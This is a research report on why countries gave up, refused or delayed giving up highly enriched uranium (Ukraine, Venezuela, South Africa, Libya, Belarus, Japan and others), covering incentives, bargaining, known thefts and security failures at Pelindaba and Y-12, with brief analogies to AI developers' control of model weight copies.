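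### Ukraine, 2010–2012

In April 2010 President Obama hosted world leaders in Washington for the first nuclear security summit. Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, promised at the summit to remove all of his country's HEU by the next one in 2012, and a substantial part of it by the end of 2010.

A train took 56 kilograms of HEU in spent fuel to Russia that May. Another 50 kilograms, in fresh fuel, left in the second half of December, according to NNSA. Two flights brought low-enriched uranium (LEU) to institutes in Kyiv and Kharkiv, and three more removed the HEU from both institutes and from a university in Sevastopol. The United States also supplied safety equipment and agreed to work with Ukraine and Russia on a neutron source for research at the Kharkiv institute.

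Bunn and Harrell consider the new facility at Kharkiv critical to Ukraine's decision to give up its HEU. The institute there had the most dangerous HEU in the country, and the facility offered its scientists something to work on afterwards. The uranium had left Kharkiv by March 2012, when the second Nuclear Security Summit met in Seoul.

The summits seem to have mattered too, judging by the dates. Ukraine had promised a large shipment by the end of 2010, and five flights took place in the last two weeks of that year. The public deadline probably made both governments move faster, though Ukraine might have given up its HEU without the summits.

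### Venezuela, 2026

Venezuela's research reactor had not run since 1991. It still held 20 British-supplied fuel assemblies and some American fuel and parts, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA, EM team up to move spent fuel from Venezuela reactor* (2026). In January 2026 the Trump administration ousted and arrested President Nicolás Maduro. The US energy secretary brought up the fuel a month later, and the 13.5 kilograms of uranium had reached the United States by early May.

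The official accounts do not mention any payment to Venezuela or how the participants divided the costs. The head of NNSA called the removal a signal of "a restored and renewed Venezuela", and his deputy spoke of a foundation for future cooperation, the American Nuclear Society reported. These statements show how Washington wanted people to see the removal, but not why Venezuela agreed to it. The most likely reason is that the fuel had been useless for 35 years and, after what had happened to Maduro, refusing would have been risky and brought Venezuela very little.

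Three of these four removals followed a political upheaval: the collapse of the Soviet Union, the fall of Milošević and the arrest of Maduro. Every State Department official Bleek interviewed about Vinča described the change of government as a window of opportunity and the main reason they acted when they did. Incentives helped close these deals, but they would probably have achieved little a few years earlier.

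### What holders wanted in return

A reactor operator who still needs fuel will want a replacement before giving any up. GTRI gave developing countries and former communist states free LEU fuel, worth about $15,000 per kilogram, and paid to pack, transport and dispose of their HEU. Romania got a version of this deal in 2003. It had begun converting an American-supplied reactor to LEU but could not afford to finish, and for years the United States had refused to spend several million dollars on the fuel. The United States agreed once Romania could offer in return 14 kilograms of fresh HEU from a separate, Soviet-supplied reactor. It spent about $3.5 million on LEU but insisted that Romania contribute as well. The HEU left Romania three months after the United States proposed the package.

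Free fuel means much less to an operator who already has enough HEU for the life of the reactor. For operators who worry about losing neutrons, Bunn and Harrell report a suggestion by the physicist Alexander Glaser to offer a modern neutron guide, which carries neutrons from the reactor to the experiments. This could increase the neutrons reaching an experiment tenfold, far more than conversion would take away.

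Used fuel gives the United States a second source of influence. Since 1996 it has taken back used fuel from the main types of reactor it supplied, but only if the reactor runs on LEU or its operator has promised to convert. An operator whose storage pool is filling up has a strong reason to agree. The Serbs also had a used-fuel problem at Vinča, but there they held the leverage, and they refused to give up their fresh fuel until someone helped with the used fuel.

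The United States can also refuse to sell more HEU. Under the Schumer Amendment of 1992, it exports HEU for a reactor only if no suitable LEU fuel exists yet and the operator has committed to converting once one does. Exports fell to almost nothing. These two policies work best together, on reactors that regularly need to buy fresh fuel and dispose of old fuel. They give the United States no leverage over a critical assembly that uses the same fuel for life, or over a reactor that has already closed.

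Where security rules are strict, the cost of guarding HEU can by itself persuade an operator to give it up. In the late 1970s US regulators began requiring sites to defend themselves against a specified level of attack, and the number of American facilities with HEU or plutonium fell sharply. Harold McFarlane, an American nuclear expert, estimated that securing the material at a critical assembly in the United States costs far more than running the assembly for a year.

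Strict security rules only encourage operators to give up material if removing it saves them money. When Bunn asked a manager at Russia's Krylov Shipbuilding Institute in 2007 how much the institute would save on security without its HEU, the manager said "zero", because Russian rules would require the same protection for LEU. Russia's interior ministry also pays for the guards at many sites, so the operators hardly notice the cost. In Japan, Bunn found a reactor site where guarding eight kilograms of unused plutonium cost so little that nobody had bothered to move it.

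Prestige can help or hinder a removal. A leader who promises a removal at a summit gains some prestige and risks embarrassment by breaking the promise. But HEU also brings prestige to the people who have it. Holgate observed that it gives institute directors and scientists access to officials and meetings they would not otherwise have. Two Vinča scientists wrote to Belgrade newspapers to protest that the fuel was the only valuable thing their field had left. Their letters appeared during the summer holidays, when few people were paying attention. American officials thought the letters might have caused real trouble at another time of year.

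### Fees for rich countries and a standing offer to buy

The Department of Energy charges only high-income countries a fee for returning fuel, which saves American money for places that could not otherwise afford a removal. The fee may still be a good deal for a rich operator with used fuel, since disposing of the fuel at home would also cost money. But it gives a rich operator with fresh HEU and no waste problem a reason to do nothing.

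In 2012, when Bunn and Harrell examined the policy, the United States offered high-income countries no incentives to give up their highly enriched uranium (HEU). This is a serious gap because most civilian HEU outside the United States and Russia is in high-income countries, such as Germany, France and Canada. Bunn and Harrell pointed out that a country that can afford to remove its HEU does not necessarily want to.

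Bunn and Harrell proposed a standing offer to buy HEU from any country, at about $25,000 per kilogram for uranium enriched to 90 percent and less for used or less enriched material. Sellers would have to stop producing or importing HEU, and a site that gave up all its HEU might earn a bonus. They calculated that a ton of 90 percent enriched uranium could be diluted into power reactor fuel worth more than $40 million, so the buyer would recover part of the cost. They thought countries were unlikely to sell as much as ten tons, but buying that much would cost $250 million, and transport, security and processing would probably add a larger sum. They expected the offer to appeal most to operators of critical assemblies and of pulse reactors, which produce short bursts of neutrons, because these facilities have large stocks of high-quality HEU and don't need new fuel.

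A public offer would also encourage operators with spare HEU to come forward, including those whose stocks nobody in Washington knows about. It would have done little in Venezuela, though, because used fuel enriched to just over 20 percent would have earned almost nothing. The price is close to what Kazakhstan asked for in 1994, but Kazakhstan and Serbia both received most of their compensation in other forms. This suggests that a fixed price would be a useful addition to individual deals but not a replacement for them, which is how Bunn and Harrell propose it.

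Countries might hold out for more once they know the United States will pay. Bleek took this risk seriously, but he thought American influence in other areas would keep prices under control, and that even a deal worth several million dollars was cheap compared with the cost of a nuclear attack.

Bunn and Harrell also wanted the United States to pay for little-used reactors to close. IAEA experts had estimated that the world would need only 30 to 40 of its roughly 260 operating research reactors in the long term. Closing a reactor requires no new fuel and is often cheaper than converting it. In return for a closure, a government might offer research money, guaranteed jobs for the staff for a set period, or time at a better reactor elsewhere. But Bunn and Harrell insisted that a separate office, with its own staff and budget, should make these offers. Conversion depends on operators opening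 their reactors to visiting engineers and trusting the engineers' advice, and few operators would do so if they suspected the engineers wanted to shut the reactors down.

### How isotope producers came to switch

Makers of medical isotopes were harder to win over because their HEU businesses were profitable. Using LEU raises a reactor operator's production costs by 10 to 30 percent, but the extra cost is less than 1 percent of the price of the finished drug. Customers and governments could therefore demand a change at little cost to themselves, while each producer had good reason to wait for its competitors to go first.

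The United States had a lot of influence over this market because it supplied most of the producers' HEU and American patients had about 14 million of the 30 million scans performed each year. The Schumer Amendment originally restricted HEU exports for isotope production as well as for reactor fuel. While those restrictions applied, the main producers promised in principle to convert, but they also lobbied against the restrictions. In 2005 Congress passed the Burr Amendment, which allowed exports to the countries where the largest producers were based, and the producers continued to use HEU and resist conversion. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on them had come from the export limit, although they also had real concerns about extra waste and interruptions to supply.

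By 2012, isotope producers were again under pressure to stop using HEU. Congress was debating a bill that would end HEU exports for isotope production seven years after it became law, provided that other supplies were sufficient. NNSA was trying to get Belgian and Dutch producers to commit to firm plans to convert in exchange for one last shipment of HEU. Bunn and Harrell wanted to go further, by either banning imports of isotopes made with HEU or charging a fee of perhaps 30 to 50 percent of their value. They worried that Russia, which was entering the market with HEU and possibly with state subsidies, would undercut the producers that had switched.

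The prospect of such measures had already had some effect. South Africa's producer began converting to LEU in 2009. A $25 million American grant helped, and so did fear of a US tariff, according to one account that Bunn and Harrell cite. Persuasion was only part of the reason the industry eventually moved to LEU. Canada had little reason to convert its ageing reactor because it planned to stop production there in 2016.

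### Did they give up only what they no longer needed?

The cases give a lot of support to the view that the incentives hardly mattered and governments got rid of uranium they had no use for. Ulba had stopped making submarine fuel, and the main reactors at Vinča and in Venezuela had been idle for years. The Romanian HEU came from a reactor that had closed in 1997, and Bulgaria, which gave up 17 kilograms in December 2003, had shut its reactor in 1989. Kazakhstan gave up the unused HEU at Ulba in 1994, but ten years later it still had most of the HEU at its research centres.

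But this does not explain when the removals happened. The fuel at Vinča stayed for 18 years after its main reactor stopped, and Venezuela's stayed for 35. Unused HEU costs little to keep where security is lax, so an operator can easily leave it in place. Someone had to ask for the material and pay to remove it, and the government had to be willing to deal with them. Some holders also thought the material was valuable. Domazet called the Vinča fuel a strategic and very valuable resource of the Serbian government. That was partly a negotiating position, but the scientists who wrote to the newspapers seem to have believed it.

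Ukraine fits the sceptic's view less well, because the institutes in Kyiv and Kharkiv received LEU to replace their HEU. The dozens of reactors that converted to LEU and kept running fit it even less. Operators who were still using HEU generally wanted a working substitute. Lack of need does seem to have made a deal cheaper and easier, and it might do the same for copies of model weights that no customer uses.

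These cases probably make giving up HEU look easier than it usually is. Countries can decline American offers, as GAO notes, and case histories of successful removals leave those refusals out. Officials also chose the easy sites first. One told Bleek that the strategic approach was "picking the ripe fruit", and another said that Romania had moved up the list because new Russian rules were delaying shipments of used fuel from elsewhere. By September 2005, eight operations had returned just 122 kilograms to Russia (Baine, *Cleaning House*, Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

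The stated motives also call for caution. The Vinča contract disguised a payment for uranium as packaging costs, and the price paid to Kazakhstan is still secret. Bleek's interviews add information missing from some of the official accounts, but most of his sources were American officials, who knew their own government's reasons much better than those of the governments giving up uranium. For Ukraine and Venezuela, the public record consists largely of announcements by the agencies that removed the uranium, so their entries in the table below are the least certain.

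| Case | What the holder gave up | What it received | Who paid | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 1994 | About 600 kg of HEU | Cash and aid worth $30–40 million | United States | 15 months from first approach |
| Serbia, 2002 | 48 kg of fresh HEU | $700,000, help with used fuel and waste | United States, NTI, IAEA | About 16 months; used fuel left years later |
| Romania, 2003 | 14 kg of fresh HEU | LEU for another reactor | United States, with a Romanian share | 3 months from the proposal |
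| Ukraine, 2010–2012 | All its HEU, including 106 kg in 2010 | LEU, safety equipment, a neutron source, credit at the summits | Mainly the United States | About 2 years from the pledge |
| Venezuela, 2026 | 13.5 kg of uranium in used fuel | Removal of the fuel, perhaps better relations with Washington | Not published | About 3 months from the request |

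## Case histories: refusals, delays and reversals

South Africa turned down a US offer much like the ones Serbia and Ukraine had accepted. Belarus accepted an offer and then changed its mind. Libya stopped its last shipment when the fuel was already packed, and Japan kept a large stock for nearly half a century before giving it up. All of these governments gave reasons, and money could resolve only some of them.

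### South Africa's bomb uranium

South Africa's apartheid government built six or seven nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. In 1990 technicians took out the highly enriched uranium (HEU) and cast it into ingots. About 220 kilograms remained in a vault at Pelindaba, a research centre near Pretoria that armed men broke into in 2007. The Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives* draws on private letters between the two countries' presidents to describe the American campaign to remove the uranium.

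In August 2011 President Obama proposed that South Africa turn the ingots into harmless reactor fuel with American help, a deal the White House would then celebrate at the 2012 summit in Seoul. President Jacob Zuma replied that his country needed the material and could guard it. In 2013 Obama asked for a separate stock, the HEU in some old reactor fuel, and offered 350 kilograms of fresh low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel. The offer was worth $5 million, or about $14,300 per kilogram, close to the value per kilogram of the free fuel that other countries had received. Technical experts held preliminary talks, but Zuma never accepted.

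South Africa's first reason for keeping the uranium was commercial. It had used some of the bomb uranium to make isotopes, a business that earned $85 million a year. At Bunn and Harrell's proposed price of $25,000 per kilogram, all the ingots would have brought in about $5.5 million, less than a month of isotope sales. But the sales no longer depended on the ingots. South Africa had started making isotopes with LEU around 2009, and by American estimates it was using only about 7.5 kilograms of HEU a year, none of which it needed. Officials then argued that someone might one day discover a new commercial use for HEU, a claim that is hard to disprove and would justify keeping the uranium forever.

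The other reason was fairness. Abdul Samad Minty, for years the country's leading nuclear diplomat, objected that the United States was campaigning against small civilian stocks while keeping thousands of weapons. "People who smoke can't tell someone else not to smoke," he said. Some officials complained privately that the Americans did not trust Africans with nuclear material. Gary Samore, who coordinated Obama's policy on weapons of mass destruction, told Minty that nuclear disarmament was not going to happen and that waiting for it was a dangerous excuse.

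Minty's complaint about the bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states was reasonable, but it did not address the American worry about theft. The uranium at Pelindaba could be stolen whether or not the United States gave up its warheads. Still, Samore had nothing to offer in reply, because the United States could pay for fuel and transport but would not disarm in exchange for 220 kilograms of uranium.

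South Africa did not object to every removal. In the same month as Obama's first letter, the United States announced the return of 6.3 kilograms of American-supplied HEU in spent fuel from South Africa (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Another Success Story in the Fight to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism*, 2011). The government seems to have felt differently about uranium it had enriched itself. Xolisa Mabhongo, a former ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Center for Public Integrity that the ingots were South Africa's property and that he did not think any incentive would work.

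By 2015 Obama's advisers were "playing hardball", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Fissile hoard threatens key SA-US deal* (2015). This pressure also failed. Creamer Media's *South Africa and Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) notes that South Africa had still not agreed when the last nuclear security summit took place in 2016. The ingots do not seem to have been removed since.

### Libya's last shipment

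Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and sent its fresh HEU to Russia the following year. By late 2009 it had only 5.2 kilograms left, in spent fuel at the Tajoura research centre near Tripoli. American and Russian teams had loaded the fuel into seven casks, and a Russian cargo plane was due on 21 November. On 20 November the Libyan government ordered the teams to stop, and the plane eventually arrived, waited and left empty.

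American experts had seen only one armed guard at Tajoura and did not know whether his gun was loaded, according to a leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Tripoli, *Libya Halts Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel Transfer* (2009). They asked the director to disable the loading crane so that an intruder could not use it to move the casks. They also warned that if the fuel stayed in the casks for three months, its heat could crack them and release radioactive material.

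Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the Libyan leader's son, explained the decision to the American ambassador on 27 November. He said Libya was "fed up" and had expected compensation for abandoning its weapons programmes, including military equipment, a nuclear medicine centre and help with destroying its chemical weapons. He also complained that the authorities in New York had made difficulties over his father's tent during a recent visit and had not let him see Ground Zero. In return for the fuel, he wanted a message to his father reaffirming the relationship, according to the U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libyans Seek Renewed Commitment from U.S. in Return for Progress on HEU* (2009). The ambassador said he would try to get one, but he refused to tie the shipment to any specific favours and told Saif that Libya's own bureaucracy had caused many of the delays.

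Libya wrote to the Russian authorities on 15 December so that the shipment could go ahead. According to the U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Cable 09TRIPOLI1022* (2009), the foreign minister told the ambassador three days later that there would be no problem, just as the United States had to commit or withdraw $800,000 for another plane. The casks, which held the last of Libya's HEU, left on 21 December, one month late.

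The 5.2 kilograms of fuel was of little use to a bomb-maker, since it was about a fifth of the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold. Its main value was as leverage, because the casks could not safely stay where they were and Obama had made nuclear security a personal cause. It was also the last thing Libya had to withhold. Serbia's science minister had worried that his country would lose its influence once its fresh fuel was gone, and Libya acted on the same worry. When a supplier is late in delivering what it promised, the holder has a reason to keep something back.

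### Belarus's suspended pledge

Belarus inherited its HEU from the Soviet Union, which had developed a mobile nuclear power plant at the Sosny institute outside Minsk. In April 2010, after Washington had left him out of the first nuclear security summit, President Alexander Lukashenko announced that Belarus had hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapon-grade, and that he was willing to negotiate. About 85 kilograms went to Russia that autumn. On 1 December Belarus promised to give up the rest before the 2012 summit in return for technical and financial help. *Bringing Belarus Back to the Table* (Pomper, 2011) reports that South Korea, the summit's host, was prepared to invite Belarus if it kept the promise.

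On 19 December, police in Minsk violently broke up a protest against election fraud and arrested hundreds of people. The United States responded with sanctions, and in August 2011 Belarus suspended the uranium removal until Washington lifted them. The Moscow Times' *Belarus Suspends Uranium Shipments* (2011) reported that the foreign ministry promised to store the material securely in the meantime. American officials insisted on treating the uranium and the sanctions as separate issues. Pomper thought Lukashenko had little desire to give up the leverage he believed the uranium gave him.

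The HEU at Sosny could be worth stealing as well as useful in negotiations. Pomper estimated the stock at nearly 100 kilograms of fresh HEU, including 40 kilograms enriched to 90 percent, enough for one or two weapons. NTI estimates at least 170 kilograms, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's 2026 estimate is 100 to 1,000 kilograms.

Fifteen years later the uranium is still in Belarus, and Lukashenko is still offering to discuss it. In September 2026 he mentioned nuclear materials, potash fertiliser and the reopening of embassies as subjects for a deal with the Trump administration, according to Pozirk's *Łukašenka’s bargaining chips for Washington* (2026). An American envoy came to Minsk that month, but Belarus released only 25 prisoners when observers had expected hundreds. By late October the deal seemed to be slipping away, according to Pozirk's *Łukašenka signals interest fearing that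 US deal may slip away* (2026). The main sticking point was a transit route for potash, and neither side seems to have emphasised the uranium.

Lukashenko has gained little by keeping the uranium. He has won relief from sanctions mainly by freeing prisoners. But the uranium costs him little to store, and it gives him one more thing to offer an American president who wants an agreement. Unlike Libya, Belarus also faced no physical deadline, since fresh fuel can stay in a vault for decades without cracking its container.

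### Japan's Fast Critical Assembly

Japan at first refused to give up the nuclear material at its Fast Critical Assembly in Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, but later agreed. The facility opened in 1967 to study the cores of fast reactors, which work without the material most reactors use to slow neutrons. It held 331 kilograms of plutonium and hundreds of kilograms of HEU. In 2012 Bunn and Harrell urged Japan to close or convert it. In 2014 Prime Minister Abe promised to remove all the plutonium and HEU, and by April 2016 it had gone to the United States. Obama called the removal the largest ever from one country, Nuclear Engineering International reported. However, Project Sapphire had taken about 600 kilograms out of Kazakhstan.

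The stated reason for keeping the material was scientific. When the assembly opened, its designers believed that the experiments needed HEU and plutonium. By 2014, better technology and decades of experience meant that the assembly could continue without them, according to the White House's *Removal of All Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium from Japan’s Fast Critical* (2016). The two countries also started joint research projects so that the assembly would still be used for important work. The United States similarly promised the scientists in Kharkiv a neutron source.

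Japan may also have agreed because it was giving up little. Its fast-reactor programme was in trouble, and its prototype, Monju, had hardly run since an accident in 1995, so the experiments at Tokai may have mattered less than before. The White House had good reason to present the assembly's future as bright. Japan also gave up only a small share of its plutonium, keeping more than 40 tonnes from its power reactors, at home and in Europe. The material had almost no bargaining value for a close American ally, and a public promise brought Abe credit without making him look as if he had yielded to pressure.

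### Russia after 2013

Russia has by far the most HEU-fuelled reactors and has converted hardly any. In December 2010 it agreed to study, with American help, whether six research reactors could run on LEU. One of them, the small Argus reactor at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, was converted in 2014. Bunn and Harrell had wanted a much broader plan that would convert many reactors and close unneeded pulse reactors and critical assemblies. They pointed out that several institutions run these reactors, so Russia would first need a body with the authority to decide for all of them.

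Nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia broke down between 2013 and 2016. The agreement that covered most American nuclear security work in Russia expired in June 2013 and was replaced with a narrower one. After Russia seized Crimea the following year, the United States suspended much of its nuclear cooperation with Moscow. In December 2014 Russia ended most of the joint security work at its own sites and said it would pay for the work itself. In October 2016 it also ended the agreement to study converting six Russian research reactors to low-enriched uranium, in response to American sanctions and other measures it considered unfriendly. The studies do not appear to have resumed.

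Russia still accepted HEU from other countries, however. Poland's last HEU went there in September 2016, weeks before the agreement on the studies ended. Russia had strategic and commercial reasons to take back fuel it had supplied, and the United States paid for much of the work. Conversion, by contrast, required Russian scientists to change reactors they were using and to let American engineers help.

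Converting reactors would barely change Russia's stock of HEU, which comes to hundreds of tonnes and is mostly military, and Russia can enrich more whenever it wants. Russian officials can cite both facts against conversion, but these concern what the state could do with uranium and don't reduce the risk that someone steals fuel from a research institute. Russia has also started up PIK, a new high-flux reactor near St Petersburg that runs on uranium enriched to 90 percent, so its civilian demand for HEU is likely to last for decades.

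### American exceptions

The United States has not always followed the policy it recommends. The Burr Amendment of 2005 exempted the main isotope producers from limits on HEU exports. Its supporters argued that patients came first. Molybdenum-99 loses half its radioactivity every 66 hours, so hospitals cannot stockpile it, and a handful of old reactors made nearly all of the world's supply. Producers and doctors feared that restrictions on HEU might interrupt that supply.

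Critics of the amendment replied that the earlier law had allowed exports to continue as long as the producers cooperated on conversion. Later events mostly support them. A serious shortage occurred in 2009 and 2010 because ageing reactors in Canada and the Netherlands were out of service, even though the export exemption was already in force. That does not prove that strict limits would have been harmless, but the age of the reactors was clearly the more urgent danger. The amendment also ordered a National Academies study, which concluded in 2009 that making the isotopes with LEU was feasible. Congress reversed course when the bill to phase out these exports became law in January 2013. The ban took effect in January 2022, after a two-year extension.

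American reactors were slow to convert too. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the reactors it licensed to switch to LEU once suitable fuel and federal money were available. Several university reactors that could have used existing fuel then waited about 20 years for the money. The most powerful American reactors have a good technical reason for the delay, since they are still waiting for the new uranium-molybdenum fuel. As a partial remedy, the 2016 National Academies study recommended that they run on uranium enriched to 45 percent or less until the LEU fuel was ready. Bunn and Harrell had suggested a similar compromise for a few reactors that were hard to convert. Changing fuel twice would cost more and might delay the final conversion, which helps explain why operators preferred to wait.

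A newer American project is harder to defend as a delay. The Department of Energy is developing the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment in Idaho with Southern Company and the reactor developer TerraPower. It will use more than 600 kilograms of HEU, about as much as Project Sapphire removed. In 2023 a group of former officials and nonproliferation experts urged the department to reconsider, because the United States had discouraged HEU in new civilian reactors for decades and other countries could now cite the experiment to justify using it themselves. Supporters answered that HEU allows a much smaller reactor, that the experiment will be short and on a guarded federal site, and that commercial versions will use less enriched fuel. The department went ahead, and Idaho National Laboratory began making the fuel in 2025.

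The supporters are probably right that the experiment adds little risk of theft. The diplomatic harm is more serious, since any country that wants to keep its HEU can also argue that its reactor is special, its guards are good and its need is temporary. But American inconsistency does not explain every refusal. Minty objected to American nuclear weapons, not to a research reactor at a university, and Lukashenko objected to sanctions, so perfect consistency on civilian reactors would probably not have changed either man's mind.

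### Conditions that defeat an offer

Engineering and money can do more about continuing use than about any other obstacle. Japan gave up its material once the assembly could work without it, and the isotope producers switched to LEU when it had become practical and their access to HEU was at risk. Russia's new reactor and the Idaho experiment show the limit of this approach, because designers who are free to choose HEU will keep finding uses for it.

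Bargaining value is harder to deal with, because American interest helps to create it. If Washington offers political concessions for uranium, other holders learn to wait for the same. If it refuses, as it did with Belarus, the uranium may stay where it is for many years. In Libya, the ambassador took a middle course, offering a general assurance but nothing specific. This worked for a government that wanted better relations and held dangerous casks, but neither condition applied in Belarus in 2011. The better course is to finish a removal quickly while relations are good. Belarus made its pledge only 18 days before the crackdown that wrecked it, and the two sides had expected to complete the shipments more than a year later.

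A holder who considers a demand unequal may refuse even when the uranium has little practical use. By 2015 South Africa's ingots earned almost nothing, but giving them up would have meant accepting a rule that the United States did not apply to itself. A larger payment could even have made the offer less acceptable, by suggesting that the country's rights were for sale. A rule that also applied to the United States might have helped, at least with officials who cared more about status than about future profits.

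Iran is a different problem because it enriched its own uranium. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement it shipped more than 11 tonnes of LEU to Russia, but after the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran built up a new and more dangerous stock. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. President Trump has demanded that Iran hand the uranium over, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*. In November 2026, with a second war unresolved, inspectors still could not verify the uranium's location or condition, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported. They also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it had stopped enriching, according to Infobae's *La agencia atómica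 de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el* (2026). Even if Iran gave up all of its enriched uranium, it could replace it unless it chose not to enrich more or was unable to.

Most countries that gave up HEU could not make more, so one shipment removed it for good unless a supplier sent them new fuel. An AI developer can replace what it gives up, which puts it closer to Iran's position than to Libya's. It can delete the weights from a data centre and reload them the same day from any copy it has kept. A promise to hold weights at fewer sites would therefore need continuing checks, whereas removing HEU mostly requires one accurate inventory and a flight to take the material away.

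## Theft records for uranium and for model weights

The known thefts of highly enriched uranium (HEU) are few and small, and most did not happen at research reactors, the kind of site that the removal programmes emptied.

### About 20 known cases

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material escaped official control. Governments report these incidents voluntarily. By the end of 2025, the database listed 4,626 incidents, 359 of which probably involved trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most of the lost or stolen material came from industrial and medical equipment and could not fuel a bomb.

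HEU and plutonium appear in very few of these incidents. For 1993 to 2018, the IAEA (2019) counted 12 trafficking cases involving HEU and two involving plutonium. Another four cases had uncertain intent, and 19 had no apparent link to trafficking.

The most detailed public list, reproduced in Bunn's *Beyond Crises*, is older. It is the last list of individual HEU and plutonium cases that the IAEA published, and it has 18 entries from 1993 to 2007. Three were accidental losses, including a package that someone in New Jersey threw away. The other 15 were deliberate, and five of those involved less than a gram. Bunn adds a few well-documented thefts that governments never confirmed to the IAEA, which brings the public total to about 20.

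The 18 listed cases involve less than 8 kilograms of HEU in total, under a third of the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold. Three seizures, in St Petersburg, Prague and Moscow, account for about 94 percent of it. The table also includes two thefts that are not on the IAEA's list. Details of the naval theft come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*, and details of the Prague case come from Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*.

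| Place and year | HEU | People involved | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, 1992 | 1.5 kg | An engineer at the plant | Arrest on another suspicion |
| Andreeva Guba, 1993 | 1.8 kg | Two naval servicemen | Arrest before they could smuggle it abroad |
| St Petersburg, 1994 | 3.0 kg | A man who had stolen it from a nuclear facility | Arrest |
| Prague, 1994 | 2.7 kg | A group that included a former nuclear institute worker | Police seizure |
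| Moscow, 1995 | 1.7 kg | A man who had stolen it from a nuclear facility | Arrest |

No seizure of a kilogram or more of HEU appears to have been reported since 1995. The Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI) can't have caused the drop, because it began nine years later. The older conversion programme is also an unlikely cause, since the HEU in these cases came mainly from Russia, where hardly any reactors converted. Better security at Russian plants and the country's economic recovery are more likely explanations, although there is too little data to be sure.

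### Insiders and powder

Leonid Smirnov, the Podolsk thief, had worked at the Luch plant for more than 25 years. His job included weighing HEU, recording it and distributing it to research teams, according to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. PBS, which interviewed him in 1996, reports that he took 50 to 70 grams at a time while his colleagues were out smoking. At that rate, collecting 1.5 kilograms took about 21 to 30 thefts. He kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony.

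The plant's rules allowed for some "irretrievable loss" during processing, and Smirnov kept each theft small enough to pass as part of it. The plant's records never showed anything missing. Police found the uranium only after arresting him on suspicion of stealing equipment, according to Atomic Archive.

Luch had no radiation detectors at its doors. Detectors would have made the thefts riskier, but they can miss radioactive material. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a test in which a security expert carried a radioactive sample through a detector five times and set off the alarm only twice, although the manufacturer had chosen the sample and was confident that its machine would detect it.

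Bunn and Sagan found that an insider committed or helped with every HEU or plutonium theft whose circumstances are known. But Bunn acknowledges in *Protecting Against Insider Threats* that there are only a few such cases. In the others, nobody noticed a loss until police seized the material, which he takes as a strong sign of insider theft. The inference is reasonable, since an outsider who breaks in usually leaves some trace, but the claim that insiders commit all nuclear thefts still depends on it.

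Most of the stolen material was also easy to take in small amounts. Nearly all known seizures appear to have involved material from plants that process HEU or plutonium in bulk, as powders or liquids, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*. These plants have to measure their stock by weight, which is never exact, whereas research reactor fuel comes in separate pieces that an inspector can count.

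So the theft record gives only limited support to the programmes that removed HEU from research reactors. It mainly shows where a worker can steal small amounts without anyone noticing. A group that wanted enough for a bomb in one theft might well have preferred a reactor with poor security, and some sites were very poorly protected. Bunn cites an American team that visited a foreign site between 2005 and 2010. The site held enough HEU to require Category I protection, the strictest level, but had no perimeter fence, intrusion sensors, video surveillance or vehicle barriers.

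Removal can also temporarily create new opportunities for theft. To downblend spent fuel, a plant first has to dissolve it, which turns countable pieces into bulk material. The fuel also has to be transported. Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost 55 percent of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993 happened during authorised transport, and that the share in the past decade was nearly 70 percent. These figures cover all radioactive material, so they are weak evidence about the risk to an HEU convoy with hundreds of guards.

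However, even specialists can be careless when they travel. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear Negligence* (2018) describes a team from Idaho that went to Texas to collect nuclear material. The team left a small disk of plutonium, used to calibrate its detectors, on the back seat of a rented car outside a hotel, and overnight someone smashed the window and stole it.

### Break-ins at Pelindaba and Y-12

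In November 2007 two groups of armed men attacked Pelindaba, where South Africa keeps its weapons-grade uranium. One group got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled intrusion detectors and reached the emergency control centre, where they shot a worker after a struggle. Guards drove off the other group. William Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, writes in a paper for the Stanley Foundation that the men who got in went undetected for 45 minutes. According to Bunn, they left without encountering the site's security forces.

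The armed attackers spent a long time inside a site with hundreds of kilograms of HEU but took no uranium. Nobody has established what they wanted. The South African government treated the attack as common crime. It may have been a burglary, but two teams attacked from different directions, which suggests more planning than most burglaries need.

Y-12, the Tennessee complex that receives fresh HEU from abroad, is the main American store of weapons-grade uranium. In 2012 the government budgeted about $150 million to protect its uranium and buildings. Despite this security, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through four fences early on 28 July that year and reached the outer wall of the storage building. They hammered on it, spray-painted it and poured blood on it. Guards noticed them only after they had been on the site for more than 80 minutes and at the building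 for about 20.

Alarms had gone off at the fences, but false alarms were so common that nobody hurried to check. An officer inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers, although it was 4:30 in the morning. At first only one officer drove out, and he stayed in his car, talking on the phone to his supervisor. Investigators later found faulty cameras and sensors, overdue maintenance and confusion about which sensors mattered most. Norman Augustine, whom the energy secretary had appointed to review the failure, thought a well-armed group could probably have followed the protesters in.

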